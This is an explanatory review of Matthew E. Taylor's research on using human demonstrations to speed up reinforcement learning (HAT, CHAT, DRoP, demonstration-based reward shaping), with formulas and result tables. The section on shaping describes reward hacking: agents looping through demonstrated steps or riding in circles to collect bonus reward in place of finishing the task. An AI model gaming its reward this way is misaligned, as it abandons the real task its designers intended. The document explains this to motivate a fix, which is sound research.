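# Matthew E. Taylor's work on speeding up reinforcement learning with human demonstrations

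## Background: learning from reward and learning from a demonstrator

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent needs only a score, not examples of good behaviour, but it usually needs an enormous amount of practice. Between 2010 and 2019, the computer scientist Matthew E. Taylor and various co-authors tried to reduce this practice. They first recorded a person performing the task, often for only a few minutes, and built methods that let an agent start from the recording and then outperform the person.

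In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Input*, Taylor (2018) thinks a non-technical person can help an RL agent in three ways, by demonstrating the task, giving feedback while the agent learns, or providing a curriculum of tasks to practise on. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) later argued that RL was never really autonomous, because people choose the problem, write the reward function and decide whether to deploy the result. Since people are involved anyway, it makes sense to use what they know about the task, and ignoring it typically slows learning a good deal.

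### Learning from reward: the Keepaway example

Much of this work used Keepaway, a small part of simulated robot soccer. *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) describes the game in full. In the usual version, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a 20 by 20 metre square. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or the ball leaves the square. The takers follow fixed rules, and so do the keepers without the ball, who go after a loose ball or run to get open for a pass. Only the keeper with the ball has to learn what to do.

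The state is that keeper's situation, described by 13 numbers: 11 distances, such as the distance to the nearest taker, and two angles that measure how open each passing lane is. The keeper has three actions: hold the ball, pass to the nearer teammate, or pass to the farther one. The reward for an action is the number of time steps, each a tenth of a second, that the ball stays in play before the next decision, so the rewards of an episode add up to its length. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. One bad policy is "always hold." It keeps the ball for 2.9 seconds on average, according to UT Austin's *Learning to Play Keepaway*, the benchmark's web page.

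The agents in most of Taylor's papers do not store a policy directly. They estimate Q-values. Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s; in Keepaway, that is how much longer the team will keep the ball. After each action the agent corrects its estimate. In the algorithm called Q-learning the correction is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right) - Q(s,a)$$

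Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, b stands for any action the agent could take there, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The error δ is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward and the new state. Suppose a keeper's Q-value for holding is 60 time steps. It holds, 5 steps pass, and the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 75. With γ = 1, the new estimate is 5 + 75 = 80, which is 20 more than the old one. With α = 0.05, the Q-value rises by one, to 61.

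Wang and Taylor used those values of α and γ for Keepaway in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (2017). Their Keepaway agents ran Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum in the formula with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may never discover that it has underrated another action. The standard remedy is to choose an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the one with the highest Q-value. Wang and Taylor set ε to 0.1, so one decision in ten was random.

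Learning from reward works eventually, but the agent performs poorly at first. In the Keepaway experiments in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011), every Q-value begins at zero, so all actions are rated equally and the agent plays at random. UT Austin gives an average episode length of 5.3 seconds under random play and 13.3 seconds under a good hand-written policy. The agent has to close that gap through small corrections like the one above. In the 2011 experiments, an agent without demonstrations needed 13.5 simulated hours to reach an average of 14 seconds.

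The number of possible states makes this worse, since it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Keepaway's variables are also continuous, so the agent cannot keep a table with a row per state. It has to use a formula with adjustable weights, which applies each correction to similar states as well. Keepaway is easier in one respect, because it gives reward all the time, while many tasks give it only at the goal. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, a set of tutorial slides, point out that an agent with no prior knowledge at first explores such a task entirely at random, and that more complex tasks require more experience. In a simulator, gathering this experience takes processor time (30 simulated hours of Keepaway took about two and a half real ones), but a physical robot has to gather it in real time.

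### Learning from a demonstrator

Learning from demonstration avoids the random phase. A person performs the task while the computer records each state and the action the person took in it. A classifier such as a decision tree then learns to predict the action from the state, as in ordinary supervised learning. Taylor and colleagues had their demonstrators watch the match on a screen and press a key to pass. If they pressed nothing, the keeper held the ball. Each person recorded twenty episodes.

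A pure imitator of this kind gets no reward signal, so it cannot learn from its training that one of the demonstrator's habits was a mistake. In the 2011 paper, one demonstrator, a researcher with many years of Keepaway experience, kept the ball for an average of 10.4 seconds per episode. Agents that learned from reward alone ended at 14.3 seconds. A faithful copy of the expert would have started far ahead of those agents but finished about four seconds behind them.

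A learner can sometimes perform better than its demonstrator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a decision tree trained on recordings of human pilots flew more smoothly than the pilots had, because it averaged out their many inconsistent and correcting actions. Such averaging would not fix an error that all the pilots shared, such as a preference for the wrong altitude.

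Wang and Taylor list four sources of error in an agent that has just copied a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator may play badly. The demonstrator may also play inconsistently, passing one time and holding the next in what looks like the same state, in which case no fixed rule can reproduce the recording. Even when the play is good and consistent, the classifier that summarises the demonstration may lose information, because a decision tree groups similar states together and some states in a group then get the wrong action. Finally, a demonstration never covers every state, so the classifier has to extrapolate to those the demonstrator never reached.

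Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the recording, not the person. The person sees a picture of the field while the agent gets 13 numbers, so two situations that look different on the screen can be nearly identical in the numbers. A sensible player who acts differently in them will then appear inconsistent.

Wang and Taylor argue that an agent can reduce the harm from inconsistent demonstrations, from summarising them and perhaps from unseen states if it checks how certain the classifier is before following it. They don't list bad play, and the check wouldn't help with it when the demonstrator has a consistent bad habit, because the classifier will be confident about that habit and the agent will need reward to correct it.

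### From transfer between agents to transfer from people

Taylor came to demonstrations from transfer learning, which he studied with Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin. Transfer learning uses knowledge from one task or agent to speed up learning in another. One direct method is to copy the Q-values, but that requires the two agents to store their knowledge in compatible forms. *Towards Reinforcement Learning Representation Transfer* (Taylor and Stone, 2007) addressed the case where the forms differ. *Cross-Domain Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor and Stone, 2007) introduced Rule Transfer, which led directly to the work with people.

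Rule Transfer has four steps:

1. An agent learns a first task, the source task, and records pairs of states and actions while it plays.
2. A standard rule-learning program condenses the recording into a short list of if-then rules.
3. A translation table, which Taylor and Stone wrote by hand, replaces the variables and actions of the source task with those of the target task.
4. A new agent learns the target task with the rules as advice, which it can override as it gains experience.

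One of the translated rules for Keepaway tells the keeper to pass to the farther teammate if a taker is within 4 metres, no taker is within 12.8 metres of that teammate, and the passing angle is at least 36 degrees. The agent that produced the rule had never played soccer but had learned Ringworld, a grid game in which a player escapes a single pursuer by running to one of two targets.

To see whether the rules helped, Taylor and Stone compared learning curves on three measures, and the later papers kept them with small changes. Jumpstart is how much better the agent performs at the very start than an agent without the extra knowledge. Final performance is the level at the end of training. Total reward is the area under the learning curve, which the 2011 paper computes for n hours of training as

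$$\text{total reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{n} (\text{average episode reward at training hour } t)$$

The averaging is necessary because Keepaway gives one point per time step however well the team plays. A weak team and an excellent one both collect 36,000 points in an hour, but the excellent team does so in fewer, longer episodes. Total reward also depends heavily on when the experimenters stop. If two agents end up equally good, a longer experiment makes one agent's early lead smaller relative to the total.

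With advice from Ringworld, the best variant raised initial performance in Keepaway from 7.8 to 11.9 seconds, final performance from 21.6 to 23.0 seconds, and total reward from 757 to 842. Taylor and Stone also tried a less similar source task, Knight Joust, in which a player tries to cross a board past an opponent. Rules from Knight Joust raised initial performance even more, to 13.8 seconds, but barely changed final performance or total reward. They guess that very basic knowledge, such as keeping away from the opponent, helps an agent do better than random play but doesn't guide it to the best policy. A large jumpstart is therefore weak evidence that an agent will learn well afterwards, including when the advice comes from a person.

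The Ringworld result is somewhat weaker than it appears. Taylor and Stone built the game to resemble Keepaway and based the chance of capture on how often real Keepaway episodes ended at a given distance, so the two tasks are more alike than "grid game" and "robot soccer" suggest. The comparison also leaves out the agent's 25,000 training episodes in Ringworld.

Rule Transfer was suitable for people because its rules depend only on what the first player did, not on how that player learned or stores its knowledge. Taylor and colleagues explain that nothing more direct would work because a person has no table of Q-values to copy, probably could not supply a complete and consistent one on request, and would soon tire of rating one state-action pair after another. But a person can play while the computer records the play.

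In the workshop paper *Integrating Human Demonstration and Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor and Chernova (2010) replaced the first agent with a human and called the result Human-Agent Transfer (HAT). Sonia Chernova had worked on learning from demonstration with Manuela Veloso, studying agents that judge when to rely on the demonstrations they have and when to ask an expert for more. Halit Bener Suay joined Taylor and Chernova for an interim version, *Using Human Demonstrations to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, and for the full paper of May 2011.

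### Mario, and why scores do not carry over between papers

The second main test bed is Mario, a public reimplementation of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent runs through a level and collects points. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) lists the main ones: 1,024 for finishing the level, 16 for a coin, minus 42 for getting hurt and minus 512 for dying. The agent has 12 actions, one for each combination of direction (left, right or neither), jumping or not, and running or not.

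The papers use the same actions but describe the state differently. Brys and colleagues gave their agent six variables, with about 7,000 possible combinations: whether Mario can jump, is on the ground and can shoot, which way he faces, and the horizontal and vertical position of the nearest enemy. A year later Suay and colleagues used 27 variables, with 3.65 × 10¹⁰ combinations, including 16 yes-or-no entries for enemies in nearby cells and four for obstacles just ahead. Wang and Taylor also used the larger description. The choice affects the demonstrations as well as the learning. The six variables include no information about pipes, so when a person jumps over one, the recording includes the jump but not the reason for it.

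Keepaway also changed. The 2007 experiments used a 25 metre square and an older version of the simulator, and agents without help reached 21.6 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds in 2011. Raw scores from different papers are therefore mostly not comparable, though comparisons within a paper are sound.

### Where a demonstration can enter

The methods use the recording differently. In one approach, the agent uses it to choose actions at some steps, doing what the demonstrator would probably have done and updating its Q-values from the outcome. The main form of HAT works this way, as does its 2017 refinement, CHAT. CHAT's first author was Zhaodong Wang of Washington State University, where Taylor then worked.

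Another option is to add extra reward for acting like the demonstrator, which is called reward shaping, or to start the Q-values somewhere better than zero. Tim Brys of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was first author of the 2015 paper on this approach, and Suay was first author of the 2016 paper; Taylor and Chernova co-authored both. This option overlaps with the first. One variant of HAT adds a fixed bonus to the Q-value of the demonstrator's action, which Taylor and colleagues describe as equivalent to a shaping reward.

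Brys and colleagues recognised only these two routes, action choice and values. When the agent is a neural network, the demonstration can also set its initial weights. The network trains on the recording until it predicts the demonstrator's actions, then continues learning through RL. Gabriel V. de la Cruz Jr. was first author of the group's work on this kind of pre-training.

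## Letting the demonstrator's policy choose actions: HAT and CHAT

HAT works like Rule Transfer but starts from a person instead of a trained agent. The person records a demonstration, a rule-learning program condenses it into if-then rules that cover every state, and the agent then learns the task through RL, with the rules influencing its choice of actions.

In the main experiment, the Keepaway expert, whom the paper calls Subject A, played 20 episodes. Taylor and colleagues put this at under 3 minutes, though 20 episodes averaging 10.4 seconds come to about three and a half. A program called JRip reduced the recording to four rules. With x₀ to x₁₂ standing for the 13 state variables, they are:

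- If x₁₁ is between 74.84 and 76.26 and x₃ ≤ 5.99, pass to the nearer teammate.
- Otherwise, if x₁₁ ≥ 53.97, x₄ ≤ 5.91, x₀ ≥ 8.45 and x₈ ≤ 7.06, pass to the nearer teammate.
- Otherwise, if x₃ ≤ 4.84, x₀ ≥ 7.33, x₁₂ ≥ 43.66 and x₈ ≤ 5.57, pass to the farther teammate.
- Otherwise, hold.

The variables x₁₁ and x₁₂ must be the two passing angles, since no distance inside a 20 metre square is that large. The top rule applies only within a window of 1.4 degrees, which is probably an accident of this recording. In cross-validation the rules predicted over 87% of the player's actions. This is less impressive given that always predicting "hold" would have been right about 70% of the time in the Keepaway recordings that Wang and Taylor made later.

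### Three ways to use the rules

Taylor and colleagues tried three ways of letting the rules influence learning. Value Bonus adds 10 to the Q-value of whichever action the rules recommend. Extra Action gives the agent a fourth option, doing whatever the rules recommend, besides holding and the two passes. The agent learns from reward when to choose it. Under both methods, the agent must follow the rules for its first 100 episodes.

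Probabilistic Policy Reuse, which Fernando Fernández and Manuela Veloso had developed for transfer between agents, has no such fixed period. At each step the agent follows the rules with probability ψ, acts at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The reuse probability ψ starts near 1 and shrinks by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.999, the number of updates it takes to halve is

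$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693$$

After about 2,300 updates, ψ is down to a tenth of its starting value.

How long ψ takes to halve depends on how often it shrinks. Wang and Taylor write that it shrinks at every time step. If they mean the simulator's steps of a tenth of a second, it halves in about 70 seconds of Keepaway. In *Human–agent transfer from observations*, Banerjee and Racharla (2020) implemented a version of HAT that shrinks ψ once per episode. At that rate, with eight-second episodes, halving takes about an hour and a half.

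The per-step reading is probably wrong for Mario. Wang and Taylor tested their Mario agent with and without the demonstrator's classifier every 5,000 episodes, and the agent did significantly better with the classifier. If ψ had been multiplied by their Mario factor of 0.9999 at every step, it would have fallen below 1% after 5,000 episodes of only ten steps each, and the classifier could hardly have mattered.

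### What the rules did for learning

Taylor and colleagues ran each method ten times, for 30 simulated hours per run.

| Method | Jumpstart (seconds) | Final episode length (seconds) | Total reward | Hours to reach 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | – | 14.3 | 380 | 13.5 |
| Value Bonus | +0.57 | 15.1 | 401 | 10.1 |
| Extra Action | −0.29 | 16.0 | 407 | 8.6 |
| Probabilistic Policy Reuse | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 | 7.9 |

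All three methods raised total reward significantly, but only Extra Action significantly raised final performance. Total reward adds up 31 hourly averages, so the rise from 380 to 411 means episodes lasted about one second longer on average over training. Taylor and colleagues used policy reuse in their remaining experiments. With the other methods, some runs had started well and then stopped improving. They never saw this with policy reuse, probably because the rules lose their influence as ψ shrinks.

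Subject A kept the ball for 10.4 seconds, but an agent using the rules from that play had a negative jumpstart, starting slightly below an agent with no demonstrations. The four rules seem to have captured almost none of the expert's skill, despite their 87% accuracy. They still sped up learning, perhaps because they made the agent pass in more useful situations than random play would. The experiments don't test this explanation, and Taylor and colleagues list what determines the jumpstart as an open question.

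### Which demonstrations help

They then varied the demonstrations but used policy reuse each time. Subject B was new to Keepaway but practised for about 100 games before recording. Subject C was an expert in learning from demonstration and practised for 10 games.

| Demonstration | Demonstrator's mean episode (seconds) | Jumpstart | Final | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 episodes | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
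| B, 20 episodes | 10.5 | +3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| C, 20 episodes | 11.3 | +0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| A, 10 random episodes | 7.5 | −2.23 | 15.8 | 407 |
| A and C, 10 longest each | 17.2 and 18.0 | +2.15 | 15.7 | 431 |
| A and C, 10 shortest each | 4.6 | +0.37 | 16.1 | 419 |
| B, no passes to the farther teammate | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |
| B, game at about five times normal speed | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |

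Subject A had by far the most experience with the game, but A's recording helped the learner least of the three full sets. B played no better than A but gave the learner a much larger jumpstart, so the demonstrator's score is a poor guide to how useful the recording will be. B's style may have been easier to capture in a few rules.

Pooling the longest episodes from A and C gave the highest total reward. The shortest episodes still gave 419, which Taylor and colleagues take as evidence that any demonstration beats random exploration. But this is a weak test of bad play, because the longest and shortest episodes are halves of the same recordings by the same two people. Keepaway is also noisy, so some of the short episodes probably contain sensible decisions that turned out badly.

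The handicapped recordings are a better test because the experimenters made the play itself worse. B's episodes became less than half as long. At the higher speed, B kept the ball for 4.3 seconds, less than the 5.3 seconds UT Austin reports for random play. Agents trained on these recordings learned more slowly than agents trained on B's normal play but performed as well in the end, and they still beat agents trained without demonstrations.

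A recording that bad seems unlikely to teach the agent much about good play. Some of the gain might come from following any fixed set of rules early on, instead of choosing each action at random. Taylor and colleagues could have tested this by running policy reuse with rules that contain no human knowledge, such as "always hold," but they report no such control.

Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the quantity of demonstrations may matter more than their quality, because the jumpstart fell significantly when they halved A's recording. But the ten episodes they drew were also worse, averaging 7.5 seconds instead of 10.4, so both quantity and quality changed. Playing time therefore fell by more than half, from about 208 seconds to 75. Total reward, if anything, suggests that quality matters more. Halving the recording lowered it by 4 points, while across sets of 20 episodes it ranged from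 401 to 431 depending on who played and how. Drawing several random halves with the same average episode length as the full set would have been a fairer test. There were also only three demonstrators, and Taylor and colleagues limit their claims of significance to those three.

### CHAT: following the demonstrator only when the classifier is confident

HAT follows its rules equally readily in a state the demonstrator met many times and in one the demonstrator never came near. CHAT adds a check. At each step:

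1. With probability ψ, the agent consults a classifier trained on the demonstrations. If the classifier's highest confidence reaches a threshold, the agent takes the corresponding action. If not, it takes a default action, which can be doing nothing or acting at random.
2. Otherwise, it acts at random with probability ε and takes the action with the highest Q-value the rest of the time.
3. It updates its Q-values from the result, whichever way it chose the action.

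Wang and Taylor tried three measures of confidence. For the Gaussian version they take all the states in which the demonstrator chose action i and compute their mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, which describes how widely they spread. The confidence in action i at state x is

$$C_i(x) = \exp\{-(x-\mu_i)^T \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\mu_i) - \alpha_i\}, \qquad \alpha_i = \ln 2\pi|\Sigma_i| - 2\ln P_i$$

where Pᵢ is how often the demonstrator chose that action. Confidence is high when x is close to states in which the demonstrator often did the same thing. When the states for one action form several clusters, each cluster gets its own Gaussian.

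This number depends on the spread of the recorded states, and therefore on the units of the state variables, and it can exceed 1. Because it isn't a probability, a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean "80% sure," and Wang and Taylor had to find the threshold by tuning.

The neural network version has two hidden layers of 50 nodes and a softmax output, which gives the actions positive scores that add up to 1. The decision tree version uses the share of training examples that the tree classifies correctly in the leaf where the current state falls. A leaf with few examples can get a perfect score by luck. In Mario, the thresholds were 0.8 for the Gaussian version, 0.6 for the network and 0.85 for the tree.

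Suppose a Mario agent is using the Gaussian version and ψ has fallen to 0.5. With ε = 0.1, it consults the classifier on 50% of steps, acts at random on 5% and uses its Q-values on 45%. On one step, it consults the classifier, which gives its highest confidence, 0.86, to running right while jumping. Mario takes that action because 0.86 is above the 0.8 threshold. If the highest confidence had been 0.62, the agent would have taken the default action. That is reasonable at the start of training but wasteful later, when the Q-values may give a better action.

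Wang and Taylor trained the Gaussian classifier on a fixed agent's play and compared its suggestions with what the agent did. Raising the threshold made the suggestions more reliable but left very few of them.

### CHAT in Keepaway and Mario

For Keepaway, a person recorded three styles of play: a simple one that passed only when the takers came close, a more active one that was deliberately inconsistent, and a novice's. A trained agent supplied a fourth set of demonstrations. Wang and Taylor compared the Gaussian version of CHAT with an improved HAT that used a separate decision tree for each kind of pass.

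| Demonstrations | Mean episode (seconds) | HAT jumpstart | HAT classifier accuracy | CHAT jumpstart | CHAT classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10.5 | +2.53 | 90.6% | +3.42 | 83.2% |
| Inconsistent | 10.1 | +2.26 | 84.4% | +3.37 | 80.2% |
| Novice | 7.45 | +1.44 | 92.9% | +3.49 | 84.4% |
| Trained agent | 10.1 | +3.26 | 91.2% | +4.55 | 86.1% |

In every row, the less accurate classifier gave the larger jumpstart. Accuracy measures how well a classifier predicts the demonstrator's decisions, most of which are holds. A tree can therefore score well by recognising when to hold and still make serious mistakes in the few situations where a pass matters.

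The novice's play gave CHAT as good a start as the competent player's. Wang and Taylor attribute this to CHAT putting less weight on actions the classifier is unsure about. That would remove erratic mistakes but not consistent ones, so it may not fully explain the result. CHAT may get much of its jumpstart from holding by default and passing in a few obvious situations that even a novice would recognise.

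Over 20 hours, CHAT reached a total reward of 290.4 with the simple demonstrations, compared with 270.3 for HAT and 219.8 without demonstrations. With the inconsistent demonstrations, CHAT reached 283.6 and HAT 251.6. The confidence check helped more when the player was inconsistent, as expected if it filters out states where the player's choice is hard to predict. Wang and Taylor also let classifiers with five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, vote on the action. This beat the best single threshold but took more computation.

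In Mario, a human demonstrator played 20 episodes in about 15 minutes and averaged 1,876 points. CHAT started significantly higher than HAT but scored below the demonstrator throughout training. Wang and Taylor attribute this shortfall to the complexity of the game. Their conclusion that CHAT outperformed the original demonstrations therefore holds only for Keepaway.

A learning curve can also make the agent look better than it is, because the demonstrator's policy chooses some of the actions. Banerjee and Racharla tested this on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They saved the learners' own policies during training and ran each for 1,000 episodes without the demonstrator's help. HAT agents scored higher than ordinary RL agents during training, but their own policies improved more slowly. Banerjee and Racharla think the demonstrator keeps the agent in a small set of states,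 so it learns little about the rest. The demonstrator's help inflates final scores less in long experiments, because ψ has shrunk almost to zero by the end.

### Learning when to follow the demonstrator

CHAT still needs someone to tune both the threshold and the decay of ψ. In DRoP, Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, replaced both with two estimates for each state, one of how well the agent does by following the demonstrator and one of how well it does by following its Q-values. After each action, DRoP updates the estimate for whichever source chose it:

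$$C(s) \leftarrow (1-F(\alpha))\,C(s) + F(\alpha)\,[\,G(r) + \gamma\, C(s')\,]$$

Here F(α) is the learning rate and G(r) is the reward, and for the demonstrator's estimate one of the two also depends on the classifier's confidence. The agent usually follows the source with the higher estimate and occasionally chooses between them by chance. Wang and Taylor tested DRoP with random demonstrations in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. DRoP ended at 942, against 951 for plain Q-learning, and followed the demonstrations in 2% of its actions. With good demonstrations it reached 2,411 and followed them 32% of the time. In the 2019 conference version, Wang and Taylor also show that CHAT's performance dips as ψ falls, which suggests that the agent has to relearn what the demonstrator had been doing for it.

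In *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence* (2019), Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor extended CHAT to pairs of agents that each see only part of what the demonstrator sees. Banerjee and Racharla extended HAT to recordings that don't include the demonstrator's actions by training a model to infer each action from the change in state.

### Handing over control in recent work

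Researchers still use an existing policy to get a learner started, and timing the handover is still a problem. In jump-start RL, a method from 2023, a guide policy acts for the first h steps and then the learner takes over. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports unstable results for this method on complex tasks, where someone has to set the handover schedule by hand. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained robot model as the guide. It influences the learner's training objective but doesn't choose its actions, and they switch it off once reward is clearly improving.

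Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, describe a method that chooses between an existing policy and the learner at every step, much as HAT does. The learner acts if its proposed action has an estimated value that exceeds the episode's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that shrinks during each episode, so that the existing policy can usually finish the task, but rises across episodes until the learner acts alone. They recommend giving the learner about 20% of the steps even at the start, because otherwise nearly all the training data would come from the existing policy, as it does when HAT starts with ψ close to 1. On continuous-control benchmarks, their method reached the goal more often than the methods they compared it with, including after the existing policy had stopped acting.

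*FARL* (2026) describes an automated system for designing RL training. A fixed policy plays the early part of an episode and hands over to the learner once the state meets a set condition. The probability of this help starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero when the learner has used 80% of its training steps. The learner never trains on the fixed policy's actions, whereas a HAT agent updates its Q-values from the actions the demonstrator's policy chooses. The system counts the fixed policy's steps in the training total and tests the learner without help.

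## Turning demonstrations into extra reward: shaping

HAT and CHAT change which actions the agent takes, but not its rewards. With reward shaping, the agent chooses its own actions but learns from the task's reward R plus an extra reward F, which here favours acting like the demonstrator.

The agent may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step and gets 10 points at the exit, and the designer adds 4 points whenever it repeats a demonstrated step. An agent that takes such a step, walks back and takes it again earns 2 points per round trip, so with enough time it does better by never leaving. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, cite a real case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop to collect its bonus repeatedly. The problem still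 arises with reward functions written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed finishing.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score:

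$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, a step forward in the maze earns the difference in potential and the step back costs the same amount, so the loop gains nothing. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only those two remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. The return of every policy that starts in s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

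Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, including the last state of an episode cut off by a time limit. Otherwise the total shaping reward depends on where the episode ended, and the agent may learn to end it in the wrong place.

The guarantee also does not cover how fast the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25 by 25 grid the best potential available, the true value of each state. When its Q-values started at −1 or at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked well, and 0.01 worked better. With this potential, a correct action earns exactly zero and a wrong one slightly less, so if all Q-values start at −1, the first wrong action the agent tries looks better than the correct one it has not tried.

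### Potentials that depend on the action

A demonstration contains information about actions, which a score for states cannot fully express. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of states and actions:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum cancels as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s,a), which depends on the action the agent takes first. The value the agent learns is therefore Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), not Q(s,a). Suppose the demonstrated action is really worth 10 and has a potential of 1, while another action is worth 9.5 and has a potential of 0. The agent learns the values 9 and 9.5 and picks the wrong action. To undo this, it has to add the potential back when it chooses:

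$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q_{\text{learned}}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\,]$$

Behboudian and colleagues give this rule as a condition of the 2003 guarantee. Brys and colleagues, who built their 2015 method on such a potential, cite the guarantee but do not mention adding Φ back.

### Similarity to the nearest demonstrated state

Brys and colleagues wanted Φ(s,a) to be high if the demonstrator had taken action a in a state similar to s. They scaled every state variable to run from 0 to 1 and measured the similarity between the current state s and a demonstrated state s_d with a Gaussian:

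$$g(s,s_d) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s-s_d)^T\Sigma^{-1}(s-s_d)\right), \qquad \Sigma = \sigma I$$

The potential of (s,a) is the highest similarity between s and any state in which the demonstrator took action a. If the demonstrator never took that action in the recording, the potential is zero.

Here σ is a variance, not a standard deviation. For a task with one state variable, σ = 0.2 (the Cart Pole setting) and γ = 1, the potential at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest demonstrated state with the same action is exp(−0.01/0.4) = 0.975. At a distance of 0.4, it is exp(−0.16/0.4) = 0.670. An agent that moves from the second position to the first, and takes the demonstrated action in both, earns an extra reward of 0.975 − 0.670 = 0.305.

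The agent can use this potential as a shaping reward, as the starting point for its Q-values, or as both. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the first two come to the same thing for potentials over states. Imagine one learner that starts at Q₀ and receives F, and another that starts at Q₀ + Φ and receives only the task's reward. After the same experience, the first learner's correction is proportional to

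$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's Q-values are higher by Φ, so its correction contains the same γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), but they come from the Q-values instead of the reward. The two learners therefore always make the same corrections, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, they also choose actions the same way. When the potential depends on the action, so does the difference in Q-values, and the shaped learner behaves like the other one only if it adds Φ to its Q-values when choosing actions.

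When the Q-values start at Φ, the agent begins by copying the demonstrator's action from the nearest recorded state, apart from random exploration, because that action always has the highest potential. The value of σ affects only how strongly the agent prefers that action.

In Cart Pole, Brys and colleagues used both starting values and shaping rewards. If they did not add Φ back, the learned values would eventually count against the demonstrated actions, and the guarantee would not apply. In Mario they used only starting values, because adding the shaping reward made the results worse. The Mario results labelled "shaping" therefore involve no extra reward, so they had no need to add Φ back.

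They suspect that shaping rewards did badly in Mario because the agent's six variables leave out so much of the game. The discount factor γ, which was 0.9 in Mario, may also have contributed. An agent that copied the demonstrator perfectly would have a potential of 1 at every step and receive a shaping reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 each time. Müller and Kudenko describe this as a general problem with continuous potentials, since small improvements earn a negative reward when potentials are positive and γ is below 1. The penalties cancel out in the long run but can mislead an agent that has just started learning.

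### Shaping against HAT in Cart Pole and Mario

Brys and colleagues made ten recordings of each type and used each one in ten trials, for 100 trials per condition. In Cart Pole, the demonstrator was a nearly optimal RL agent that made 5% of its moves at random. Recordings ranged from 1 to 4,096 steps, and the learners trained for 1,000 episodes.

Shaping reached nearly optimal policies with recordings orders of magnitude shorter than a decision tree needed to imitate the demonstrator well. HAT also needed longer recordings, because its classifier couldn't summarise a policy from a few steps. But Cart Pole suits shaping unusually well. Brys and colleagues note that two well-chosen samples, presumably one for each direction, are enough to demonstrate an optimal policy.

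With the longest recordings, HAT and the plain decision tree both beat shaping. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 205 random moves. These mostly don't affect a decision tree's choices, because deliberate moves outnumber them, but the shaping method gives a random move the same potential as a deliberate one. More data from a noisy demonstrator can therefore make shaping worse.

In Mario, each learner received a recording of one game by one of four demonstrators:

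| Demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Partly trained RL agent | 962 |
| Hand-written program that always goes right and sometimes jumps or runs | 1,250 |
| Human | 1,924 |
| Nearly optimal RL agent | 2,619 |

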